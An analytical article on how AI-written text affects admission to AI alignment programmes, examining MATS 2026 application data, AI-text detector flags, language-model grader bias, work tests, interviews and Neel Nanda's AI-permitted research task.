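| Human prose written from the outline of an AI story | 8% | 68% |

A mentor who rejected everyone Pangram flagged would turn away most people in the first row, who supplied the ideas, and accept most people in the second row, who did not supply them.

IdeaLens is not ready to replace the mentor's judgement. The second row is based on 50 short stories by 17 computer scientists, and stories are very different from arguments about AI alignment. General-purpose models also give different results on such stories. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI ideas in 98% of them and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. An alignment post may also contain ten ordinary points from its author and one decisive objection from a model, and a verdict on the whole outline could easily miss the model's contribution.

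The NeurIPS chairs rejected 178 papers outright, largely on high Pangram scores, but for another 123 they let the authors appeal with a version history. These authors had to identify a version from before the AI edits that already had the paper's substance, and show that the model had added nothing substantive and that they had checked its changes. A detector can't get this evidence of who did the thinking from the finished text, but a newcomer who keeps an outline and early drafts could give it to a mentor.

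## AI-written answers in MATS applications for summer 2026

MATS ran Pangram on the written answers of nearly everyone who applied for its summer 2026 fellowship, then checked whether the applicants Pangram flagged did worse. This is more direct evidence about alignment mentors than data on freelance employers or admissions officers, because the applicants were trying to get into alignment research and the outcome was whether mentors wanted to work with them.

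The comparison is one of 31 analyses on a website outside MATS's own domain. The site's front page, MATS (2026), dates the analyses to 10 May 2026 and names no author. Some of the technical notes cite an instruction file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent probably did part of the work. Two of MATS's own pages confirm the outline of the programme. MATS describes 120 fellows, 100 mentors and a multi-stage application for summer 2026, and says it selects about 4–7% of applicants. Neither page mentions the detector results.

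It is safer to rely on the site's tables than on the summaries around them. The text of MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* says that streams ranked roughly 60–70% of the top tenth of empirical applicants by grade. But the table shows that they ranked only 28.7% of the top fifth, so they can't have ranked more than about 57% of the top tenth.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

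In the first stage, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or technical governance. A language model rejected those who clearly fell short. In the second stage, language models graded the remaining applications against rubrics. The third stage was the first in which mentors chose. Applicants who got that far applied to particular streams, which invited some of them to interviews or work tests and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* has the numbers:

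| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the AI screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached Stage 3 | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream took an interest | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. (The site's description of the process says that about 600 people reached Stage 3, which doesn't match the table.)

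Language models therefore removed about 1,400 people before any stream read their applications. For the empirical track, by far the largest, each applicant's grade was

grade = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

on a scale from 0 to 4. Technical execution combined machine-learning engineering, software engineering and maths. Research skills counted for less if the applicant's experience was in a distant field. Good prose earns nothing directly under this formula, though a well-told account of a project could persuade a grader that the applicant has more research skill than they do.

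The AI screen also advised each stream on each applicant, from "strong advance" to "strong reject". MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the screen had recommended 97.7% of the applicants whom streams went on to rank, but it had also recommended 91% of all applicants. Streams ranked 3.0% of the applicants it recommended to them, barely more than the 2.8% they ranked overall. Its strong recommendations were more useful, since streams ranked 5.9% of those applicants. Its rejections were also useful, since streams overruled only six of the 803.

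### Half of the governance answers, few of the writing samples

MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* covers the 2,104 applicants who submitted enough text for Pangram to score. It counts a text as flagged if the score is at least 0.9 out of 1. By that standard, 772 applicants (37%) had at least one flagged text. The rate varied enormously with what they were writing:

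| Text | Number scored | Average score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing sample 1 | 378 | 0.16 | 7.1% |
| Writing sample 2 | 307 | 0.19 | 11.7% |
| Reasons for top three choices | 1,977 | 0.22 | 21.8% |
| Empirical, question A | 516 | 0.38 | 38.0% |
| Empirical, question B | 1,072 | 0.33 | 33.4% |
| Policy and strategy, question A | 116 | 0.42 | 42.2% |
| Policy and strategy, question B | 291 | 0.44 | 44.0% |
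| Technical governance, question A | 111 | 0.51 | 51.4% |
| Technical governance, question B | 236 | 0.52 | 50.8% |

Nearly every applicant gave the answer in the third row. In it, they apparently defended their choice of theories of change, which are accounts of how a line of work would reduce the risks from AI.

An obvious reading is that people write their own essays and let a model fill in forms. Applicants presumably chose writing samples from existing work, some of it from before ChatGPT, but they wrote the other answers for the application, against a deadline. The workload later in the process suggests how tempting it is to use a model. One successful applicant for the following cohort recalls in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* having about a week to answer 14 questions from nine streams. The answers came to about 4,500 words and took 20 to 25 hours.

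If that reading is right, a mentor who wants to see an applicant's own prose should ask for something the applicant wrote earlier. But relying on the sevenfold gap between 7% and 51% would be a mistake.

The gap is partly due to Pangram scoring text in windows. A long sample reaches 0.9 only if nearly all of its windows look AI-written, while a short answer may have only one window. Texts that weren't flagged account for more than half of the first sample's average score of 0.16. The two samples' average scores (0.16 and 0.19) are not far below the reasoning answer's (0.22), but the governance answers still average far above all three.

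The samples also came from fewer than 400 people, who may differ from the other applicants. As time passes, fewer applicants will have writing from before ChatGPT. A student who finishes a four-year degree in 2026 started it at about the time ChatGPT came out, and may have no university writing from before then.

The governance figures are awkward for MATS because the governance tracks depend most on writing. According to MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, the rubric for these tracks replaces technical execution with analytical communication. In predicting which applicants streams would rank, the analytical communication grade was better than guessing (AUC 0.664) but worse than the research skills grade (0.790). Both figures are rather uncertain because only 32 of the 423 applicants in that comparison were successful.

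### What a flag does to the odds

The clearest comparison uses the reasoning answer, because nearly everyone wrote one. Streams ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answer Pangram flagged and 9.7% of the others. Converted back into people, the percentages give:

| Reasoning answer | Ranked | Not ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 408 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 1,397 |

Overall, the odds that a stream ranked an applicant were 172 to 1,805, or 0.095. For applicants whom Pangram flagged, the odds were 22 to 408, or 0.054, so a flag multiplies the odds by about 0.57. This factor is the likelihood ratio, the 12.8% of ranked applicants whom Pangram flagged divided by the 22.6% of the rest whom it flagged.

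A flag is weak evidence. The inverse of 0.57 is about 1.8, close to the ratio of 1.6 for a polished post in the hypothetical pool of 100 candidates once everyone could use AI. A clean score is even weaker evidence, because it multiplies the odds by only 1.13. The odds for flagged applicants were half those for unflagged ones, but the flagged group had only 22 ranked people, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

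MATS found an AUC of 0.574 using each applicant's highest score on any text, which is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AI-graded composite reached 0.712 for the same outcome across all tracks, but it had an unfair advantage because it helped decide which applicants the streams saw.

Because most applicants' highest scores were near 0 or 1, the AUC can also be used to estimate roughly how many successful applicants had at least one flagged text. The estimate is about 23%, compared with 38% of everyone else. Automatically rejecting anyone with a flagged text would have excluded nearly a quarter of the people the mentors wanted.

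### Why flagged applicants did worse

The data aren't enough to conclude that people who let a model write for them think less well. MATS acknowledges that it can't tell a penalty for AI text from a difference in quality.

Part of the explanation may be that mentors marked down prose that sounded like AI, as the admissions officers studied by Isley and colleagues did. It can't be the whole explanation, because the language models gave flagged applicants lower grades (1.47 on average, against 1.69) before any mentor was involved.

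Applicants with lower grades may also use AI more. The grades mostly measure research and engineering experience, and someone with no publications and little to report has more reason to ask a model for help. So does someone writing in a second language or applying to five programmes in the same week. None of these circumstances implies poor reasoning. Streams ranked 6.7% of technical governance applicants and 8.7% of empirical ones, and the governance applicants had far more flagged answers, so the choice of track may also contribute.

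The two groups also only roughly correspond to AI users and everyone else. At least 215 people whose reasoning answer wasn't flagged had a flagged text elsewhere in their application. Others will have used AI in ways that Pangram missed, and may have been more careful or just better at prompting.

More fundamentally, the analysis measures whether applicants made a stream's list, not how well they do research. It was done before the summer programme began, so it includes no evaluations of these fellows' work. In three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and one coding test that predicted admission did not predict those ratings at all. If mentors wrongly hold AI prose against applicants, flagging AI-written answers would predict rejection without showing who would have done good research.

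MATS reads the smaller effect in Stage 3 as a sign that most of the damage happened earlier. Among empirical applicants who reached Stage 3, the AUC fell to 0.552. But the drop may not be real, because the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap heavily, and the first figure includes every track while the second covers only one.

### Do AI graders favour AI-written applications?

Most MATS applicants had to pass screening by a language model before a mentor considered them. If models are biased toward AI prose, applicants who used it had an advantage in the first two stages, and the lower grades of flagged applicants would understate how much weaker their applications were.

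Some models prefer AI-written text, at least when it is short. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés from before the spread of language models and had several models rewrite the opening summaries. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé. After adjustment for quality, the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own text. The bias is the probability that a model picks its own version minus the probability that it picks the human one, so 82% means that it picked its own 91% of the time. The models preferred their own summaries even where human judges thought the human one was better.

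In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Telling the grader to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut the bias of Meta's Llama 3.3 from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias further by letting two much smaller models outvote the main one, although an employer who tried this would have to check that the smaller models can recognise good candidates.

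Who wrote the prose seems to affect a grader's scores less when the grader has more information. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 pairings of candidates and jobs, then had nine of the same models score the applications from 1 to 10. When the graders saw only the letter, letters by the most favored model gained 0.45 points on average and letters by the least favored lost 0.53. With the CV attached, the biggest average gain was 0.12. In the worst combination, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place in the top half because of the choice of model. All the letters were AI-written, so the experiment can't show how an unaided applicant would have done.

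Similarity to the job advertisement counted most with the graders, nearly three times as much as readability, the next feature. Employers on Freelancer.com learned to discount this similarity once applicants could produce it by clicking a button. A language model that grades each application separately can't learn to do the same from experience, so somebody would have to change its instructions.

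The closest parallel to MATS is a teaching fellowship in Ghana. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) studied 697 applicants to the fellowship. Each applicant wrote six essays, which people and GPT-4 graded against the same rubric. About 60% of the applicants relied on AI-generated text. The human graders gave AI essays higher marks at first, but they became more sceptical as they read more of them, and the AI essays' advantage halved. GPT-4 didn't penalise the AI essays.

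Awuah and colleagues randomly decided whose grades would count. Applicants who passed went on to a day of interviews, group exercises and mock teaching, run by assessors who hadn't graded the essays. Hiring rose by about 11 percentage points when GPT-4's grades alone decided who advanced. So a grader that ignored AI use did at least as well as people who had started to penalize it, which is a reason to distrust one's irritation with AI prose. But the fellowship had places to fill, and a more generous grader would also have produced more hires by sending more people to the interviews. The essays also came from teachers and were more about motivation and values than research.

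This evidence doesn't establish what happened at MATS. Its graders saw each applicant's background along with the answers, so a bias as large as the one in the résumé experiment is unlikely. MATS could measure any bias by having a model rewrite a few hundred human-written answers without changing their content, then grading both versions.

### A clearer rule for applicants

The analysis recommends that MATS keep using Pangram and make its AI policy more explicit, because the existing penalty was implicit and a clear rule would deter AI use and be fairer. The fairness argument is the stronger one. If mentors mark down AI prose without telling applicants, those who know about the penalty will write their own answers, while outsiders who assume that polished prose helps will be penalized.

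Applicants to MATS's winter 2027 cohort may not use language models to write any part of an application unless a particular form or work test allows it, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. MATS monitors for AI use and may disqualify people who break the rule. It's unclear whether the analysis influenced this rule. The pages for the summer and autumn 2026 cohorts now have the same wording, but the pages seem to share one set of answers, so the wording doesn't show when the rule began or whether summer applicants knew about it.

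A flagged answer in summer 2026 may have come from someone who saw nothing wrong with using a model. Under the rule for winter 2027, a flag suggests that the applicant ignored an instruction or that the detector made a mistake. Outright mistakes should be rare, but people who wrote their own answers and had a model correct the English are more likely to be flagged, and it is unclear under the rule whether correcting counts as writing.

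The rule also allows applicants to get their ideas from a model, as LessWrong's rule does. An applicant can ask Claude for a promising research direction and describe it in their own words in the two long answers of 200 to 600 words that the application requires. The rule covers only the application itself. MATS still encourages newcomers to publish blog posts as evidence of their ability, and an applicant can link to a post that a model wrote.

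## Timed tests and live interviews at MATS

MATS applicants write their essays at home over about a week, so they have plenty of time to consult a language model. Work tests and interviews give them less opportunity to do so, at least in principle. A test can include a problem that nobody has written about, and an interviewer can ask a follow-up question when an answer sounds rehearsed. MATS uses both, but its own data provide only modest support for the tests and almost no evidence about the interviews.

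### A made-up research problem

Many empirical streams in summer 2026 used a test of research taste, according to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. Applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a fictional setting, the "nanobot scenario". Someone who took the taste test in the next round describes generating hypotheses about an invented situation and prioritizing follow-ups. The test seemed meant to check whether applicants could reason well without becoming overconfident or overweighting irrelevant details.

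Bloggers choose their own topics, and nobody sees the ideas they drop. In the taste test, everyone works on the same question, so an assessor can compare the answers directly. An invented scenario also has no literature, so applicants can't repeat what others have written about it.

| Result | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.38 | 26 (47%) |
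| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.17 | 49 (28%) |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.89 | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.62 | 6 (12%) |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.24 | 3 (12.5%) |

Across all 393 people, the score predicted who got ranked somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.634 (95% range 0.570 to 0.694). Scoring in the top tier multiplied the odds of being ranked by about 2.5, and scoring in the "below expectations" tier multiplied them by about 0.4. Both results are stronger evidence than an AI-text flag on the reasoning answer, which multiplied the odds by 0.57.

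The composite grade that language models gave each application did about as well on the same people (AUC 0.624). The two scores were almost unrelated, so combining them could in principle improve the prediction. In MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, using both raised the AUC to 0.669, though the range for the improvement just includes zero.

Streams seem to have seen the test results, so the score may predict rankings partly because mentors acted on it. Each stream could also choose whether to use the test, and the people who took it already had better applications. Streams ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the other empirical applicants at that stage. But the AUC only compares people who took the test with each other, and their composite grades were almost unrelated to their scores, so MATS's conclusion that the AUC exaggerates how well the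 test would work on everyone doesn't follow.

### Twenty-four cheats with top marks

MATS marked 24 people as having misused AI tools in the test. They averaged 64.24 points, and the honest people in the top tier averaged 64.38, so a mentor who saw only the scores could not have told the two groups apart. If all 24 had gone unnoticed and landed in the top tier, they would have made up 30% of it.

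The cheating mark badly hurt these applicants' chances but didn't rule them out. The analysis's table shows that streams ranked three of them and took an interest in ten, almost exactly the rates for the lowest tier, although its summary says they "didn't get ranked".

The average is rough because it covers only 24 people, and it may be too high if graders were quicker to suspect unusually good answers. Nobody knows how many others cheated without getting caught, and any who did would be counted in the tiers for honest applicants. Still, the comparison shows that an unsupervised test can fail in the same way as an essay. An invented scenario stops applicants from looking up the answer, but they can still paste the scenario into a model. A time limit may make things worse, since it puts pressure on people who do their own thinking and hardly any on people who can get an answer from Claude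 in ten seconds.

Policy and governance applicants took a different, written test. Streams ranked 16 of the 82 who took it. MATS found an AUC of 0.533, with a range of 0.378 (worse than guessing) to 0.685 (slightly better than the taste test). According to a takeaway in MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, ranked applicants scored "visibly higher", but the table above it gives ranked and unranked applicants the same average (3.2) and median (3.5). The test might still be useful, but these figures don't suggest that it is.

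### Good coders and good fellows

All of these results are about which applicants mentors chose. For three earlier cohorts, MATS also has mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme, covering domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares these ratings with scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test that applicants to all three cohorts took.

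| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.709 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 0.703 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 0.783 | +0.02 |

The coding test predicted admission better than the taste test predicted rankings in 2026, but it did not predict which fellows their mentors would rate highly. MATS calls this finding robust and recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight.

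That goes too far, because only people who got in have ratings. Suppose a quarter of 100 applicants are good at both coding and research, a quarter only at coding, a quarter only at research, and a quarter at neither. Mentors give one point for each strength. Across all 100 applicants, good coders average 1.5 points and weak coders average 0.5. If the programme admits everyone with at least one strength, the good coders still average 1.5, but the weak coders who got in are all good researchers and average 1. The gap falls from 1 point to 0.5, even though mentors still give a full point for coding.

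MATS admitted a much smaller share than that, so its gap could shrink further. The fellows' ratings for mission alignment fit this explanation. They correlated negatively with coding scores in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), as we would expect if reviewers admitted weaker coders for other strengths.

Psychologists call the problem range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that tests look less predictive in a group that has already been through selection. The effect can be large when an employer tests applicants and then follows the people it hired. The MATS data therefore show only that coding scores don't help distinguish between fellows who are good enough to get in. A programme might still need to check whether applicants can code.

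Slight evidence suggests that the coding test also found people whom the composite grade had missed. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that 14 people reached the final stage in 2026 by a special route, apparently because of their coding scores. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced in the normal way.

Other information from the applications did somewhat better than the coding test, but not consistently. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that the features together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings for the three cohorts. Its text gives the figure as "less than 25%" in every case, which is wrong for two of the three, and the site's overview repeats "at most ~25%" next to the 34% figure. The summary in MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery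 (7.0–10.0)* also differs from the detailed analysis on the number of fellows in the first two samples (37 and 58, or 57 and 67).

Fitting many features to few fellows probably inflates the percentages, while range restriction probably lowers them. With at least seven features and only 55 fellows, as in the third cohort, a regression would explain about 13% of the variation even if every feature were noise. MATS singles out one feature as consistent, a reviewer's assessment of the applicant's publication record, which predicted both the mentors' ratings and whether fellows went on to publish. Applicants build that record before they apply, as they do with a blog.

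### Five hours of research engineering

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one of the 2026 streams and set a five-hour take-home test, which samples far more work than a short exercise. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 87 people completed it. Their scores had almost no correlation with MATS's composite grade (0.05) and little with the coding test (0.15). Everyone had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction is a problem here too.

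The six people who got offers from the stream averaged about 32 points on the test, and the 80 it turned down afterward averaged 22. But other streams ranked 29% of those 80. Either the test missed some good people or the other streams wanted something different, and probably both are true.

If each measure is weak, an assessor can combine several. MATS's *D1 — Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts on how many of five measures each applicant was above the median: the composite grade, the coding test, the taste test, a score for how the applicant prioritised AI risks, and involvement in AI safety. Streams ranked 67% of the applicants above the median on all five and 9% of those above it on none.

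Only 24 people were in the top group, and the count predicted rankings about as well as the composite grade alone (0.680 against 0.678). The count also partly reflects who took the taste test, because people who hadn't taken it could not earn that point, and streams ranked people who had taken it more than twice as often as those who hadn't.

### One applicant's route to an offer

The applicant who spent 20 to 25 hours on essays for the autumn 2026 round had a degree in maths and computer science and some published research, but no machine learning experience on their résumé. After a short first application, they had about a week for two tests and all their essays.

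The tests took about 90 minutes each. The taste test used the invented scenario. In the coding test, the applicant had to write evaluations of language models' outputs, with an AI assistant built into the test. A post about a finished project can't show how its author works under time pressure when the code doesn't run. This applicant spent much of the time confused by the instructions and annoyed with the assistant. They scored 435 out of 600, which they judged to be near the bottom from other people's scores online, but they still got an offer.

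One MATS applicant was rejected by eight of the nine streams they applied to. OpenAI's safety team invited them to an interview, and they thought their essay was the main reason. It described which models they would test, which evaluations they would use and how the early results would change the plan. A blog post can include the same kind of detail, and a model can supply it for a post or an essay, but the essay gave the interviewer something specific to ask about.

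In the 25-minute interview, the applicant spent roughly the first 15 minutes presenting a paper they had received the day before. The task was to work out what mattered in somebody else's research, whereas an author who chooses their own subject can stick to what they know. The applicant could have had a model write the whole talk overnight, so the presentation is weak evidence of who did the thinking. The discussion afterwards is better evidence because nobody can prepare for every question.

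The interviewer then asked about one of the applicant's written answers. The applicant was "caught a bit flat-footed", and later thought they should have spent more time reviewing it. There is no reason to doubt that they wrote it, but they had submitted it several weeks earlier, as one of 14 answers, and had spent much of their preparation reading the interviewer's old papers, which never came up. An interviewer who treated every hesitation as a sign of AI use would have been wrong here. Sending applicants the answer to be discussed before the interview would make the test fairer without weakening it much, because someone who doesn't understand an argument will still struggle when asked to change one of its assumptions.

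### Can people explain what they handed in?

Universities have more experience with this kind of check than alignment programmes do. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) found that 21 of 55 university AI policies mention checking authorship through oral examination or evidence of how the student worked. At King's College London, for example, staff can call a student to an investigatory viva, an oral examination about submitted work.

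In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) explain why they tried oral assessments at New York University. Their students submitted thoughtful, well-written project analyses, but many could not explain a single decision from their own work when questioned in class. Ipeirotis and Rizakos thought the gap was too consistent to be explained by nerves, though they didn't count how many students it affected.

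An instructor in *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) kept a written assignment, a critique of a paper about medical technology, and added an oral defence run by an AI. The instructor reasoned that students would then need to understand both the paper and their critique, whether or not a model had written the critique. A mentor who also wants to test understanding rather than catch cheats need not worry about who wrote the essay, as long as the conversation tests the skills the mentor wants.

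The best numbers come from *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026), a study of 247 students in an operating systems course. The students were allowed to use AI for their programming assignments, and an AI examiner then asked each of them three questions about specific lines of their own code. Students typed their answers and had 16 minutes in total. One language model graded the code without seeing the examination, and another graded the examination without direct access to the code.

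The two grades were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). Nearly everyone's code got top marks on the automatic tests, but the examination grade correlated at 0.42 with the student's average grade across the degree. Questioning therefore revealed differences between students that didn't show in their finished work, though it's less clear what those differences were. Students with high average grades may simply be better at examinations, and Sarne and colleagues did not compare the AI's grades with those of human examiners.

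They also kept authorship separate from understanding, so that a nervous student wouldn't be mistaken for an impostor. They cite earlier research which found that, before generative AI, about a third of beginners whose programs worked had trouble explaining their own code. So a candidate who can't explain a post may still have written all of it.

### An interview is not just a chat

Sackett and colleagues compared selection methods by their validity, the correlation between how applicants do on a test and how well they later do the job.

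| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In a structured interview, the interviewer plans the questions around the job and scores the answers on a set scale. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. Squaring a method's validity gives the share of the variation in job performance that it accounts for, which is about 18% for structured interviews and less than 4% for unstructured ones. A mentor who chats informally with each applicant and relies on intuition therefore loses most of the predictive value of a structured interview.

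*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one applicant's twelve interviews with mentors for summer 2024, most lasting 15 to 30 minutes. Some mentors wanted to brainstorm research ideas, and others asked no questions and only offered to answer the applicant's. Five of the twelve mentors accepted the applicant. An interview in which the mentor asks no questions may help an applicant choose a mentor, but it can't show whether the applicant wrote their essay.

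Work samples have lower average validity than structured interviews, but their validity varies less between workplaces. In about nine settings out of ten, a work sample should have a validity above 0.21, compared with 0.18 for a structured interview. Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples don't suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after they start. That partly applies to MATS, which takes people from other fields and trains them. A test about an invented scenario is a sensible way to avoid this problem, since it requires reasoning about experiments more than knowledge of alignment.

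None of these figures comes from AI safety research, and most of the underlying studies tested people who already had the job. The figures also predate applicants' use of language models during assessments. The figures for interviews may have held up better than those for take-home work, but this can't be checked for MATS, which has not published a comparison of interview results with fellows' later ratings.

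### Nerves, quick talkers and hidden help

The most obvious drawback of interviews is the time they take. If each of the 519 applicants who interested at least one stream in summer 2026 had a single 25-minute interview, the roughly 100 mentors would spend a total of 216 hours interviewing, or about two hours each. Interviewing all 2,203 applicants would take them about nine hours each. The actual time is higher, because popular applicants talk to many mentors and someone has to schedule the interviews. In a computing course that Sarne and colleagues mention, two five-minute oral examinations for each of 628 students took about 180 staff hours, although the examinations themselves add up to only 105 hours.

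The tests and interviews also take up applicants' time. The 2024 applicant had nine interviews in one week and spent 31 hours on the whole process. The autumn 2026 applicant spent 35 to 40 hours, including about ten preparing for a single interview. People with full-time jobs or small children may not have that much time.

An AI interviewer would be much cheaper. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had a voice model examine 73 students in two groups, for an average of 22 minutes in the first and 30 in the second. They estimate that a 30-minute examination with grading costs about $3.40 at normal prices, so MATS could examine all 2,203 of its applicants for around $7,500. But when three models independently graded the first group's examinations, they agreed exactly on only 29% of the marks. They agreed on 74% after reading each other's reasons, though this doesn't show that the grades were right.

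Live formats also disadvantage some good researchers. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) cites experiments in which programmers became more stressed and did worse when somebody watched them code. Live formats also favor fluent speakers. Huffcutt and Murphy (2023), in *Structured interviews*, imagine a technically excellent accountant who comes across as distant and loses the job to a livelier but less capable rival. They also report that some kinds of structured interview work less well for complex jobs, and alignment research is complex. Much of it consists of thinking about one problem for weeks, which nobody can observe in 25 minutes. Applicants who write well in a second language but speak it slowly are also at a disadvantage.

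Interviewers can reduce some of this. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest splitting a big question into small steps, because an applicant who has to find an example, remember its details and turn it into a story all at once may run out of working memory. Sarne and colleagues chose typed answers partly so that students could organise and revise an explanation before sending it. A mentor could also let an applicant type and revise answers in a shared document during a call.

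More time to prepare also helps slow thinkers, but an applicant who receives a paper the day before can have a model study it for them, which is the problem the interview was meant to solve. Giving applicants the paper at the start of the call would prevent this but favour people who read fast. The compromise in the OpenAI interview, a prepared talk followed by unprepared questions, seems about right, provided that the interviewer gives more weight to the answers than to the talk.

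An applicant on a live video call can get hidden help from a model that listens and writes suggestions on the screen. Ipeirotis and Rizakos made students record themselves on camera to discourage this, and Sarne and colleagues used a recorded room. Recording deters hidden help but doesn't prove there was none. Meeting in person would be far more reliable, but it would be expensive for a programme that accepts people from many countries.

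### The steps for winter 2027

For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS added a 20-minute reasoning test to the first application, which also asks for long written answers. The test covers numerical literacy, probability and spatial reasoning. Applicants who advance on the empirical track take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, and the coding assessment takes three to five hours. MATS has kept a coding test despite the advice to drop it, though a longer task at least resembles research engineering more closely. Successful applicants then apply to streams, and mentors run their own interviews and work tests in October and early November before ranking the people they want.

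The reasoning test takes few resources to run and needs no background in AI, which helps newcomers. But it resembles tests of general mental ability, whose validity Sackett and colleagues most recently estimate at only 0.23. Of the methods they compare, such tests also show the largest gap between Black and White applicants, at 0.79 standard deviations. A current model can also answer questions about probability in seconds, so an unsupervised test may mostly separate people who follow the rules from people who don't.

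Applicants to the other tracks, including policy and governance, go from the first stage to the streams' written questions without a central work test. In summer 2026, governance applicants had the highest share of answers that Pangram flagged as AI-written. Unless their stream sets its own test, an interview is the first time anyone can ask them to explain what they wrote.

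## Applications that allow AI: Neel Nanda's research task and Anthropic's hiring

MATS has a general ban on AI-written applications, but in August 2025 Neel Nanda told applicants to his MATS stream to use AI for code, prose and anything else it could help with. Anthropic at first asked candidates not to use AI at all and has since allowed it at some stages. Assessors who allow AI don't have to detect its use, but they still have to work out what the applicant added.

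### Twelve hours on a problem of the applicant's choice

Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on a problem in mechanistic interpretability, Nanda's field. Applicants could take as long as they liked to learn about the field before starting. Afterwards they sent a write-up of what they had learned, and could spend up to two more hours on a summary. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* gives the deadline as 29 August 2025.

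Nanda provided a long list of suggested problems but let applicants pick their own. Ideally, Nanda would learn something new from an application. The applicant would form a hypothesis about a model, gather evidence for and against it, and explain the result clearly. Nanda also looked for technical skill, scepticism and research taste, which applicants show in their choice of problem and the decisions they make while working on it.

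Nanda strongly recommended using language models for the research task. Applicants received a large file of papers, tutorials and source code to load into Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Applicants remained responsible for the quality of their code and writing, and Nanda warned that documents that "read like LLM slop" would fail.

Nanda allows AI because he wants to predict how well applicants will do as researchers, and researchers use these tools every day. He also drafts blog posts with Gemini's help, so a ban would have been somewhat inconsistent. The warning about slop fits the same reasoning, because an applicant who submits careless AI text shows poor judgement about their own work. But the warning, like LessWrong's old rule against the AI style, only catches text that still sounds like AI.

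The task has an advantage over a blog post because its hours are fixed, whereas a reader can't tell whether a good post took a weekend or a year. Nanda also accepted existing interpretability research as an application, but held it to a higher standard. Applicants do the task at home, though, so Nanda largely has to trust them about the hours. Since AI is allowed, using it isn't cheating, but dishonest applicants can still exceed the time limit.

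The task also takes every hundred applicants at least 1,200 hours in total, and most get nothing in return except the experience. Nanda defends it as a realistic taste of research and a fair chance for people without impressive CVs. In one earlier cohort, five of Nanda's eight scholars had hardly worked on interpretability before. Nanda still describes the assessment as very noisy.

### The five-week trial and the sprint

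A good write-up earned an applicant one of about 32 places in a paid, five-week online trial, rather than a place in the full programme. For the first three weeks, participants studied part-time, reading papers and trying small projects together. They spent the last two weeks working full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda then chose about eight people for the 12-week research phase, largely on the results of the sprint.

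Two full-time weeks come to about 80 hours, four to seven times as long as the application task. An applicant who got into the trial with a project that was mostly a model's work would have to keep producing good research for much longer, next to a partner who could see how they worked. But the 32 people work in pairs on 16 projects, so a strong partner can do a weak one's work, just as a model can. The partner can at least say who did what, and a blog post's author rarely has such a witness.

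The sprint suits a time when anyone can produce a polished write-up, but Nanda probably didn't introduce it to deal with AI-written applications. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* already describes a sprint in pairs as the main basis for offers, and reports that 19 people had completed the previous training phase and nine had continued. In a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, Nanda says that the stream relies heavily on a work task and holds no interviews.

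Its results also help other mentors. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now mentors a stream, plans to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. In the cohort with the five newcomers, five people who didn't get into Nanda's research phase found other MATS mentors through the trial. Newcomers used to need a good blog post to get this kind of attention from mentors.

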